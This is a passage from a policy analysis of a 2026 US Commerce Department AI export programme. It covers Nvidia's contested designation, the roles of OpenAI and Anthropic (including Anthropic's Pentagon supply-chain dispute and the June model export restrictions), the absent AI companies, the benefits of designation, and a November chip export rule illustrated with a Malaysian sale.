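The bluntest attack on Nvidia's inclusion was a tabloid article published hours before the designations, *Trump’s Bonkers Plot After Sex-Mad CEO Bombshell Revealed* (Latchem, 2026). It presented the inclusion as a reward for a company in the middle of a national security scandal. This isn't a very persuasive account of motive, because Nvidia had applied months before the resignation and 18 other companies also received anchor status.

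A better objection is that Commerce acted too soon. Under its own rules, officials are supposed to consider national security risks, compliance with export controls and who might end up using the technology. All three were in question at Nvidia in mid-November, and the board had not finished its investigation. Commerce could have waited without refusing the package, since it plans to designate more.

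Members of both parties in Congress have raised the underlying concern. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 November asking them to testify, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator takes aim at Trump cabinet official* (2026). Lutnick announced Nvidia's designation four days later.

Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December and agreed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the problem arose further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. When the Democratic senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to know the end users because "they're not my customers".

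That answer matters for the export programme. US diplomats will promote the packages outside China, but the suspected route to China runs through other countries. The more data centres American companies equip abroad, the more end users someone has to check. As an anchor, Nvidia is responsible for a consortium of more than 50 companies, which could mean many customers it never meets.

The argument also involves AMD to some extent. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), records that a House committee released on 19 November show that Commerce approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips intended for China. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show that any chips arrived, and licensed sales, unlike smuggling, are legal. But senators who object to any sale of advanced chips to China have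 a reason to question both companies.

### The case for it

The administration's defence is that nobody has found wrongdoing. When Nvidia reinstated Huang, Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no sign of illegal behaviour by Huang and saw no threat to national security in his return, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

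These statements carry some weight, but the administration made them after the designation, and Trump had campaigned for Huang's return. Trump also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls.

The White House also says it has consistently kept the most advanced chips away from Chinese shell companies. Commerce tightened its rules the same day it designated Nvidia's package, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls this the first policy response to the scandal. The department could argue that it was promoting American chips while policing them, which is coherent if the policing works.

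Nvidia says it has complied with export controls. Huang told the senators he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also described new compliance posts and a technology called Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate chips. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept the technology. These may well include governments that buy their own data centres to keep control of their data, which are the customers the menu is meant to attract.

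There is a practical argument for including Nvidia as well. It is a partner in ten packages led by other companies, including Amazon, so to keep it out altogether Commerce would have had to reject or rewrite those ten in addition to refusing Nvidia's own. It would also have been strange for a programme to sell American AI abroad to exclude the leading American chipmaker.

Foreign buyers may still hesitate. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that even before Huang resigned, companies that resell Nvidia's products had heard from a few uneasy customers, at least one of whom was holding back a purchase. A few anecdotes don't amount to a trend, but if buyers are nervous, the US government's backing could help Nvidia more than it would help a company without its troubles. Such buyers could also choose one of the 15 packages that include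 AMD.

Much of the criticism has now moved from Huang to Lutnick, who makes the final decision on every package. *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal* (Martínez and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen accused Lutnick of knowing about warnings of chip smuggling and doing nothing. Some of the pressure comes from inside the government. *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* (Cameron, 2026) describes sharp divisions in the Cabinet over export controls. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

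## OpenAI and Anthropic

The Journal named both OpenAI and Anthropic as future champions, but only OpenAI leads a package on the menu. Anthropic is a partner in two packages that other companies lead.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Packages led | At least 1 | None |
| Known partner roles | One of AMD's packages, and Amazon's package | AMD's broad alliance, and one other package |

### OpenAI's one-company package

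OpenAI is the only member of its own package, which consists of three products: ChatGPT Work for workplaces, Codex for writing and repairing software, and ChatGPT Edu for universities. All three are hosted services that run in data centres OpenAI owns or rents, and customers reach them over the internet. A ministry that chose this package would pay for accounts and would not have to install any servers.

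Cloud services count as hardware, the programme's first layer. In its April notice, the International Trade Administration asks for "products or services for the functions described" in each layer, so the package must supply computing power but the customer need not own the machines. It also asks applicants to describe any "managed-service arrangements", in which the supplier runs the system for the customer, so Commerce clearly expected some packages of this kind.

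OpenAI can fill the other layers more easily. It develops the models, and the three products are the applications. It can also describe the security measures that protect its customers' accounts and data. The data layer fits least well because OpenAI doesn't mainly sell data pipelines or labelling tools, but Commerce had promised to interpret the layers broadly.

The rule that each layer's largest supplier must be a member is harder to explain, because OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and neither is in the package. Unless Commerce made an exception, it must have counted OpenAI as the largest supplier of its own hardware layer. Under the notice, applicants must value goods at their factory price and services at their contract price. Customers contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT, so Commerce probably treated the owners of the data centres as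 suppliers to OpenAI rather than to the package.

It is less clear how Commerce applied the 51% standard for American hardware. The customer buys no hardware, and most of the advanced chips in OpenAI's data centres come from factories in Taiwan. Commerce may have counted the value of the computing service instead of the value of the machines, or approved the package even though it fell short of 51%.

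Allowing a consortium of one makes practical sense because some American companies want to take part without foreign partners. IFP, a US think tank, recommended that Commerce drop the consortium requirement for those companies. Commerce kept the requirement but set no minimum number of members, so OpenAI can take part alone.

### What a customer gives up by renting

A hosted package avoids the problem that senators raised about Nvidia, because OpenAI's customers never take possession of chips that they could smuggle to China. Someone could still misuse an account or share it with a person in a banned country, but OpenAI can close an account more easily than Nvidia can recover a server.

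IFP wants basic security safeguards in packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power. OpenAI's package doesn't seem to provide such access, since it gives customers finished products rather than the computers that run them.

Renting an AI service gives a government less control than owning the servers. If it falls out with the supplier or with Washington, a government that owns its servers can keep them running, while one that rents ChatGPT can lose the service the same day. Renting may also require the government to send its data to another country.

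To ease such worries, IFP suggests putting the data centres in the customer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data even from the company that operates the machines. It also recommends that exports include the means for foreign governments to evaluate American AI themselves. No public information shows whether OpenAI's package includes any of these measures. A buyer who insists on local data centres may do better with one of the packages in which OpenAI is only a partner.

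### OpenAI as a partner

OpenAI is a partner in at least two other companies' packages. It is one of the five main partners in Amazon's package, where it presumably supplies models, and the only partner in one of AMD's 11 packages. It could have further roles, for instance with Microsoft, whose customers already use OpenAI's models, but coverage of the list doesn't confirm any.

Commerce cautioned that OpenAI's inclusion in the AMD package does not imply that its proprietary models run on AMD hardware or are available in every country the package is meant for.

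The first half of the caveat is there because OpenAI decides where its proprietary models run and keeps their weights to itself. A ministry that buys AMD servers can't simply copy the model behind ChatGPT onto them. This is surprising because a reader would naturally assume that a package from a chipmaker and a model developer consists of the developer's models running on the chipmaker's chips, especially as the April notice defines a full-stack package as "an integrated offering".

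The package could still make sense if the customer used the AMD servers for other work and rented ChatGPT separately, or if it ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models on them, since the caveat covers only proprietary models. Running an open-weight model would suit a government that wants to keep its data in the country, but these models are weaker than OpenAI's proprietary ones. A buyer would therefore need to know which models the package includes before comparing it with the others.

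AMD can sell servers in some countries where OpenAI does not offer its services, so the package they share could target a country where only AMD can fully operate. The US government can also limit who uses a new model. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed in June to let the administration screen the users of its newest model.

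### Anthropic's two partner roles

Anthropic's first role is in AMD's broad alliance, where it would presumably supply Claude, perhaps as one of several models.

Coverage of the list doesn't identify the second package. It could be Amazon's, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud, though the five main partners in that package include OpenAI and not Anthropic. Nvidia's package has more than 50 companies, so Anthropic could be among them. It could also be Salesforce's, since Salesforce's agents use other companies' models, though Stan doesn't say whose.

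Claude could also reach foreign buyers through packages that don't list Anthropic. For example, if Salesforce's own models make up most of its model layer, it could offer Claude alongside them and treat Anthropic as an ordinary supplier.

The word "champion" fits OpenAI well, but "partner" is more accurate for Anthropic, which is a champion only in a weak sense. US officials will promote two packages that include Anthropic, and it should gain if either one sells, but other companies organise both packages and are responsible for them. If every partner counted as an American champion, the term would also cover SAP of Germany, NTT of Japan and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia.

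Anthropic's place also suggests that the Journal's sources counted more than just the anchors, unless they saw an earlier version of the list in which Anthropic had a larger role.

Neither Anthropic nor Commerce appears to have explained publicly why Anthropic is a partner and not an anchor.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic may have a lesser role because it has spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with another part of the government.

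Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

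After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The dispute with Anthropic, an American company, was instead about the limits it wanted to put on its own product.

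Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. On 8 April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the label while the case continued. President Trump spoke more softly about the company the same month, but the dispute went on, and the two courts eventually reached different results:

- In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the Pentagon's two actions unlawful.
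- On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in the continued integration of Claude into its systems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

These rulings concern different legal powers, so they don't contradict each other. But the second ruling left the restrictions on military work in place. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes it as a victory for both Trump and the Pentagon, so his administration had not given up the case despite the softer tone in April. Anthropic said it disagreed with the court and was considering further review.

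Commerce and the Pentagon may see Anthropic somewhat differently. In early September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He posted this a day after Lutnick spoke about the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Michael may have wanted to correct an impression Lutnick had left. However, Lutnick makes the final decision on export packages.

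### The export restrictions in June

Commerce also had a dispute with Anthropic, one more directly about exports. In mid-June, while the programme was still taking applications, the government restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

On 26 June it partly relented and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Commerce letter seen by Reuters and described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after a review of national-security concerns. That was also the last day for applications.

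At least some customers had lost access to the models in the meantime. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic was expected to reactivate the models now that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

The episode best illustrates the risk of renting AI from abroad. A foreign ministry that had built its work around Fable 5 could have lost access for two weeks because of a decision in Washington, however good its relations with Anthropic were. The same could happen to an OpenAI customer. Diplomats who promote hosted packages should expect to be asked about this risk, particularly by governments that are also talking to Chinese developers whose models they can download and keep.

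### Why Anthropic leads no package

No public evidence shows that the government demoted Anthropic as a punishment, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

Less than two months after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label on Anthropic, Commerce designated two packages that include the company. The rules required Commerce to consult the Pentagon on both. The Pentagon may not have objected, or Commerce may have gone ahead despite an objection. Either way, an administration determined to keep Anthropic out of the programme could have asked the two anchors to remove it.

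The label also does not prevent such partnerships. It restricts what contractors do for the Pentagon, so it would not cover a sale of AMD servers and Claude to a foreign health ministry. A foreign defence ministry might well ask why the American military avoids a product that American diplomats recommend. The answer would be that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's conditions, which some foreign buyers may find reassuring.

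The simpler explanation is that Anthropic may not have applied as an anchor. Commerce has not published the applicants' names. Anthropic may have preferred to join packages that other companies organise, as Nvidia does far more often than it leads its own.

Anthropic probably could have led a package. It is an American company with customers abroad, and its products closely resemble the ones OpenAI put forward: Claude for workplaces, Claude Code for programmers and a version of Claude for universities. If OpenAI could pass the five-layer test alone with hosted services, Anthropic could plausibly have done the same.

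The June restrictions may have made it harder for Anthropic to apply. Applicants had to identify anything in their package that might raise export-control problems, and for the last two weeks or so of the application window that would have included Anthropic's best models. Anthropic could have applied in April or May, before the restrictions, or built a proposal around older models. The restrictions may explain why it left the job to others, but no source shows that this was its reason.

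It is also possible that Anthropic did apply. Its proposal could then be among the 45 that Commerce has not designated.

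## Well-known AI companies that are missing

Google is the most prominent company missing from the 14 known to lead packages on the menu. Meta, xAI, Oracle and several other large American AI companies are also missing.

The table below lists 13 well-known companies that do not appear as anchors or partners in coverage of the menu. The last column shows which ones joined the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

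| Company | Main AI business | Joined the Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini models, cloud computing and AI chips | Yes |
| Meta | AI models, mostly for its own apps | No |
| xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) | Grok models | Yes |
| Oracle | Cloud computing and databases | Yes |
| Apple | AI features for its own devices | No |
| Intel | Processors and AI chips | Yes |
| Qualcomm | Chips for phones and data centres | No |
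| Broadcom | Networking chips and custom AI chips | No |
| Palantir | Data analysis software for governments and companies | Yes |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing for AI | Yes |
| Databricks | Data storage and analysis | No |
| Scale AI | Data labelling | No |
| Cerebras | AI chips | Yes |

### How certain the absences are

None of the 13 is among the five companies in the Journal's story, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* (2026). This is very weak evidence about whether they are on Commerce's list, because ten of the 14 known anchors, including AMD and IBM, were also missing from the retellings of the story.

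Only five of the 19 anchors remain unidentified, so at least eight of the 13 companies do not lead a package. The number is probably higher, because a reporter who saw Meta or Oracle on the list would have had good reason to mention it.

Partner roles are harder to rule out. The full membership seems to be known for only eight packages: OpenAI's, which has no other members, and seven of AMD's, which appear to have one partner each. None of the 13 is in those eight, or among the five main partners in Amazon's package. But Nvidia's package alone has more than 50 companies, and coverage doesn't name most of them. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, would be a natural member.

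None of the 13 companies is confirmed as the anchor of a package, as a partner in another company's package or as absent from the menu altogether. There is a little more evidence about Google than about the other 12.

### Google

Google is almost certainly not an anchor. The best evidence is the IANS report in the Free Press Journal on anchor companies with Indian American chief executives. It refers to the 19 names on Commerce's published list and picks out four: Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is one of the best-known Indian Americans in business, so IANS would almost certainly have named him if Google had been on the list. The report covers only anchors, however, so Google could still be a partner.

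The five-layer test is unlikely to have stopped Google from leading a package. Google runs data centres around the world, designs its own AI chips, develops the Gemini models, and sells data tools, security products and office software. Few of the companies leading packages could cover so much on their own. Google's chips are made largely in Asia, which could make it harder to meet the 51% standard for American hardware, but Nvidia's and AMD's chips are also made largely there.

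Google may be missing partly because it doesn't need the help. In October 2025, before Commerce had accepted any applications, Google announced plans to spend $15 billion over five years on an AI data centre hub in southern India. But strength abroad can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon and Microsoft also have data centres all over the world and both applied.

CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, sent Commerce comments on the programme in December 2025, four months before applications opened. It cited Google's AI models and TensorFlow, Google's free software for building such models, as evidence of American innovation. But the comments didn't commit any company to apply, and they are not a sign that Google meant to.

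Neither Google nor Commerce appears to have explained why Google is missing. Google may never have applied, or its application may be among the 45 that Commerce has not designated. It could still benefit slightly if someone buys either of the packages that include Anthropic, because Google owns a stake in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

### Products without the company's name

A company can be missing from the menu even though its products are in several packages, because only the largest supplier in each layer has to be a member.

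Oracle is the clearest example. A foreign university that buys ChatGPT Edu through OpenAI's package may be using data centres that OpenAI rents from Oracle.

Intel and Broadcom are also missing, but buyers could still get their chips inside other companies' products. Many Dell and HPE servers have Intel processors, and Broadcom's networking chips go into equipment sold under other brands. The absence of Intel and Broadcom is therefore much less informative than Google's.

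Meta's technology could be the most widespread of all. Meta created PyTorch, which CCIA cites alongside TensorFlow and which most AI developers use to build their models. It has also released many of its Llama models with open weights, so a server maker could put one into its package without Meta joining or possibly even knowing. Because the model is free, the company that installs and supports it would probably count as the layer's largest supplier by value.

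Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025), published 11 days before the programme's launch, gave nine examples of companies that could supply the stack's hardware, storage and data. Six of them now lead packages (Nvidia, AMD, Dell, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft), but Intel, Meta and Scale AI do not.

Meta and Scale AI were the examples for the data layer. Both work on tools that move or label data, but labelling mainly helps companies that train AI models. A foreign ministry that buys a finished model has more use for a system like Snowflake's, which organises a customer's own records.

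### Possible reasons

Apple's absence is the easiest to explain, because its AI features are part of its phones and computers and it doesn't sell AI infrastructure to governments. An anchor has to show that it can deliver and support a package in several countries. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and has never had much of a business of that kind.

The others could be missing for a wider range of reasons. Commerce has not named the applicants, so the best evidence would be a statement from a company itself, but none of the 13 appears to have made one.

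**They did not apply.** Lack of time is an unlikely reason, at least for large companies. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) announced the call for proposals on 16 March, 15 weeks before the deadline. The need to find partners may have discouraged some companies, but OpenAI made the list without any.

**Commerce may still be considering applications from some of the 13, or may have refused them.** In July the International Trade Administration said that each of the 78 applications would be "fully reviewed and processed". A refusal might never become public, because Commerce has not announced any and a company has little to gain by revealing one.

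**They may prefer the on-demand round.** Cerebras, for instance, makes unusually large AI chips and could offer customers just the hardware, without finding partners for the other layers. The round opened two weeks after Commerce announced the menu, so it is too early to tell which companies are preparing on-demand bids and which have no interest in the programme.

Several of the 13 can clearly sell abroad without the programme. HUMAIN, AMD's Saudi partner, announced plans in October 2025 to install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI systems. A month later it announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI. Palantir won a contract in 2023 to build a data platform for England's National Health Service.

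These deals show that a company can do without a designation, but not that it chose to. AMD was already doing business with HUMAIN too, and it still submitted at least 11 applications. If some paperwork can get a company faster licensing and diplomatic support, existing foreign sales are little reason not to apply.

There is no public evidence that the Commerce Secretary kept out any of the 13 for political reasons, though his wide discretion over who gets in makes it possible. It would also be odd to admit Anthropic as a partner during its court fight with the government but keep out Oracle or Palantir, which have had no comparable dispute.

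The rules also don't seem to work against particular kinds of company. Databricks competes directly with Snowflake, which leads a package. CoreWeave is in much the same business as Vultr, one of AMD's partners. Oracle has both a cloud and business software, so it has more of the stack than Salesforce does. These three are more likely missing because of their own choices, the details of their applications or the pace of Commerce's review.

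### Comparison with the Genesis Mission

The companies in the Genesis Mission are a useful comparison because they also agreed to work with the Trump administration on AI. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to combine AI with the data and supercomputers of the Energy Department's national laboratories. On 18 December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations.

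| Place on Commerce's menu | Members of the Genesis Mission |
|---|---|
| Known anchor (9) | AMD, Amazon Web Services, Armada, Dell, HPE, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Known partner only (1) | Anthropic |
| No known role (14) | Accenture, Cerebras, CoreWeave, DrivenData, Google, Groq, Intel, Oracle, Palantir, Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI, xAI, XPRIZE |

Seven of the 13 missing companies are in the last row. They were willing to join a federal AI programme less than a year before Commerce announced the menu, so they probably aren't missing because of a general reluctance to work with this administration. This matters most for Google and xAI, which both develop leading models and might otherwise seem to have avoided working with it.

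The overlap also makes it less likely that Google or Oracle was refused because the Energy Department objected to them as security risks. Commerce has to consult the department, among other agencies, on every package, and the department had already chosen to work with both companies in its own laboratories. The other agencies or Commerce itself could still have objected.

But the Genesis list can't show who ought to be on the menu, because the two programmes have different purposes. A company can help American scientists without having anything to export. Periodic Labs and Radical AI, for example, are young companies that use AI to discover new materials, and XPRIZE is a non-profit that runs competitions. None of them has an obvious reason to offer a foreign government a full-stack package.

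Conversely, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake all lead packages, but none of them was among the 24 in the other federal AI programme. They sell the networks, security and office software that a ministry needs, which matter less to a laboratory looking for new materials.

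## What a place on the list brings

A company can sell AI abroad without being on the menu, but having a designated package lets it ask the US government for four kinds of help. The International Trade Administration promised "one or more" of these benefits for each package, and only when US officials decide that the help is in the American interest.

| Benefit | What it involves | Main agencies |
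|---|---|---|
| Promotion | A place on the public menu and at programme events | International Trade Administration and its commercial diplomats |
| Priority government-to-government talks | Introductions to foreign officials and lobbying for particular bids | Commerce and State Departments |
| Faster export licence reviews | Priority for licence applications linked to a package | Bureau of Industry and Security |
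| Priority referral for federal financing | Quicker routing of requests for loans, guarantees and insurance | Export-Import Bank and other finance agencies |

### Promotion and diplomacy

The commercial diplomats belong to the US and Foreign Commercial Service, a branch of Commerce with staff in American embassies and consulates. They can present a package to a ministry or a company and arrange meetings with the package's anchor. When a US company bids for a foreign government's contract, another Commerce office, the Advocacy Center, coordinates the lobbying.

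Both offices existed before the programme, and the International Trade Administration describes the programme as a complement to them. Ordinary American exporters can already ask these offices for help, so designation mainly gives a company higher priority.

A place in the queue is worth less if there are too few staff to handle it. At a congressional hearing in July, officials warned of staff shortages at Commerce and State, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. The hearing also raised doubts about whether the two departments had divided their responsibilities clearly enough. The Foreign Commercial Service has about 200 people and is present at roughly a third of US diplomatic posts.

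David Fogel, the Commerce official responsible for the service, replied that its offices cover about 95% of the world's economic output. This is a fair answer for large markets such as Japan or Brazil, but less so for small countries, where a Chinese supplier may face no American competitor. The same 200 people also promote all other American exports. Customers will also need someone to explain how AMD's 11 packages differ.

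### Licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that controls exports of sensitive technology, handles the licences. It gives priority to applications linked to a designated package, but the standard for approval stays the same. Other departments usually review applications for sensitive technology too, and priority at BIS may not speed up their reviews.

The April notice let applicants describe their likely exports in their proposals before they knew who the customers would be. Officials may therefore already be familiar with a package when the first licence application arrives, which could save applicants some time.

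The value of a faster review depends on the destination. In July, for instance, Commerce approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). A faster review does not help a consortium selling to those buyers. It also matters little for a hosted package like OpenAI's, which sends no chips to the customer.

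### Financing

Commerce's AI Exports Team helps to "route and expedite" financing requests to the right agencies, according to its website, *Accelerating American AI across the world*. Commerce doesn't lend the money itself. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies chaired by the Secretary of State, coordinates the support, according to Baker Botts.

Three agencies offer most of the tools:

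- The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) makes loans to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from commercial banks.
- The International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad and insures them against political risks.
- The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance.

EXIM (2025) announced its support for the programme the day after the launch. Its loan guarantees have the full backing of the US government. If the buyer stops paying, EXIM repays the bank all the principal and regular interest. The bank can therefore lend to a customer it might otherwise consider too risky, or charge less interest.

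A company may also announce a Letter of Interest from EXIM, which is much weaker. As EXIM explains, such a letter sets out the terms the bank is prepared to consider after a limited review, but it isn't a loan.

Designation does not guarantee a loan, a licence, a contract or any particular form of lobbying by US officials for a package. Each finance agency still applies its own legal limits and lending standards, and Commerce can still support a rival package or a company outside the programme.

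### The chip rule of 16 November

On the day Commerce designated the 33 packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security also released an interim final rule on advanced chips that made some of the packages harder to deliver. The rule took effect on 19 November, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Such a rule can bypass much of the normal process, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

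Its two most important provisions for the menu appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Under the country rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted to someone who is not allowed to have them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

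**The remote-access rule.** Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The country rule has an exception for chips sent to companies with a US headquarters or a US parent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dell can ship servers to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a country licence if it reports the shipment, but it needs a licence to ship the same servers to a Malaysian company. The rule's summary lists no exception for designated packages.

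The remote-access rule closes a gap in export controls. In 2009, BIS took the view that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy.

A licence is now required above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed that also takes account of the precision of the calculations. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, or fewer of its newer ones. BIS adds together the totals of data centres it regards as linked. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

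BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The push for tighter controls may therefore have come from outside Lutnick's Commerce Department, which was preparing to promote exports at the time.

### A sale to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian hospital group wants to use AI to help doctors read scans while keeping patients' data on its own servers. It is considering Huawei and the package that AMD leads with Dell.

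US help would start early. A commercial diplomat in Kuala Lumpur could present the package and introduce the group to AMD. If the state owned the group, American officials could also raise the bid with the health ministry. The Commerce Department would have good reason to help, because the group might otherwise choose Huawei.

If the group chose AMD, it would sign a contract with companies in the consortium, and the US government would not be a party to it. The exporter would then need a licence, because the chips would go to a Malaysian company. Buying the servers from a local reseller would not avoid the licence requirement, because the requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia.

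The exporter would have to check who owned the hospital group, directly or indirectly. A Chinese shareholder would at least raise questions, and a Chinese parent company would probably prevent the sale. Priority review could shorten the wait for a decision but would not guarantee approval.

EXIM could guarantee a bank loan for the servers. The bank would probably want to see the export licence before it paid out, so a delay at BIS could hold up the loan too.

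The group would have further obligations after delivery. If it later rented out computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, it would need a new licence. Few hospital groups own enough chips to exceed the threshold, but a commercial data centre easily could.

The group could avoid the country licence by choosing a different kind of package:

| How the group gets its AI | Who receives the chips | Country licence |
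|---|---|---|
| Buys servers from AMD and Dell | The hospital group | Required |
| Rents computing power from an Amazon data centre in Malaysia | Amazon | Not required, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Subscribes to OpenAI's hosted service | OpenAI or its American cloud supplier | Not required |

The rule therefore gives American cloud companies an advantage in Malaysia over those that sell servers, even though both lead packages on the same menu. It also works against one of the menu's selling points. Foreign governments that want control over their own data have reason to buy servers, and in these five countries that is the option that requires a licence. (The remote-access rule has no similar exception, so chips for Amazon's data centre would still need a licence if it served a large enough Chinese customer.)

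But the rule also makes designation more valuable. Before 19 November, the hospital group would not have needed a licence just because it was in Malaysia, and a faster review would have been worth little. Now every non-American buyer in the country needs a licence, and AMD's application could be reviewed before those from exporters without a designated package.

Malaysia has a lot at stake. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts data centre and cloud investment at RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and reports that projects that rely on demand from Chinese companies are most at risk. American diplomats can do little for those projects, because Chinese customers are the reason for the rule.

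Malaysia's government told data centres to comply but asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The trade minister planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially provided the details (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

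On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). American firms are largely exempt from the country rule, so the disagreement is about the buyers who do need a licence. It could hurt Malaysia, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. Those measures could also harm a hospital group with no Chinese connections.

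### Deals that might happen anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil want economic statecraft rather than support for deals that companies would pursue anyway. On that view, diplomats and public lenders should help only when doing so changes the outcome, for example by winning a customer from a Chinese supplier or persuading a government to accept stricter security.

The menu announced in November mostly postpones this problem. A package can get onto the menu without a buyer, so Commerce has not yet approved any deals through it. When consortia find customers and ask for help, officials can refuse to support a sale that doesn't need it, because every benefit is discretionary. But the April notice doesn't require them to check whether a sale needs help.

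The Malaysian hospital group would pass the test, because Huawei is a serious competitor for its business. But AMD and Dell could ask for the same help with a hospital group that already used Dell servers and had never considered Huawei.

Commerce's usual measure of success wouldn't show how much business companies would have lost without the government. The department reported $428 billion in "client-verified deals" for 2025, according to the IANS report on the July hearing. That figure counts business that companies confirmed.

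The objection is weakest for introductions and faster licence reviews, which cost taxpayers little even if the sale would have happened anyway. It is much stronger for financing, because if EXIM guarantees a loan that a bank would have made without it, the public takes on risk and gets nothing in return. Winter-Levy and Tawil's warning still applies to the programme, although there is no evidence yet that Commerce has wasted money that way.

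The clearest examples of the administration's economic statecraft with AI chips are agreements with whole countries. When Commerce gave approved Emirati buyers licence-free access in July, the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American data centres and other AI infrastructure. Under the programme's rules, the countries where consortia sell their packages don't have to make any comparable commitment.

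### The charge of picking winners

A government that promotes 33 packages to foreign buyers can be accused of favouring some companies over their competitors. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had written on X on 6 May that in AI and cybersecurity the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

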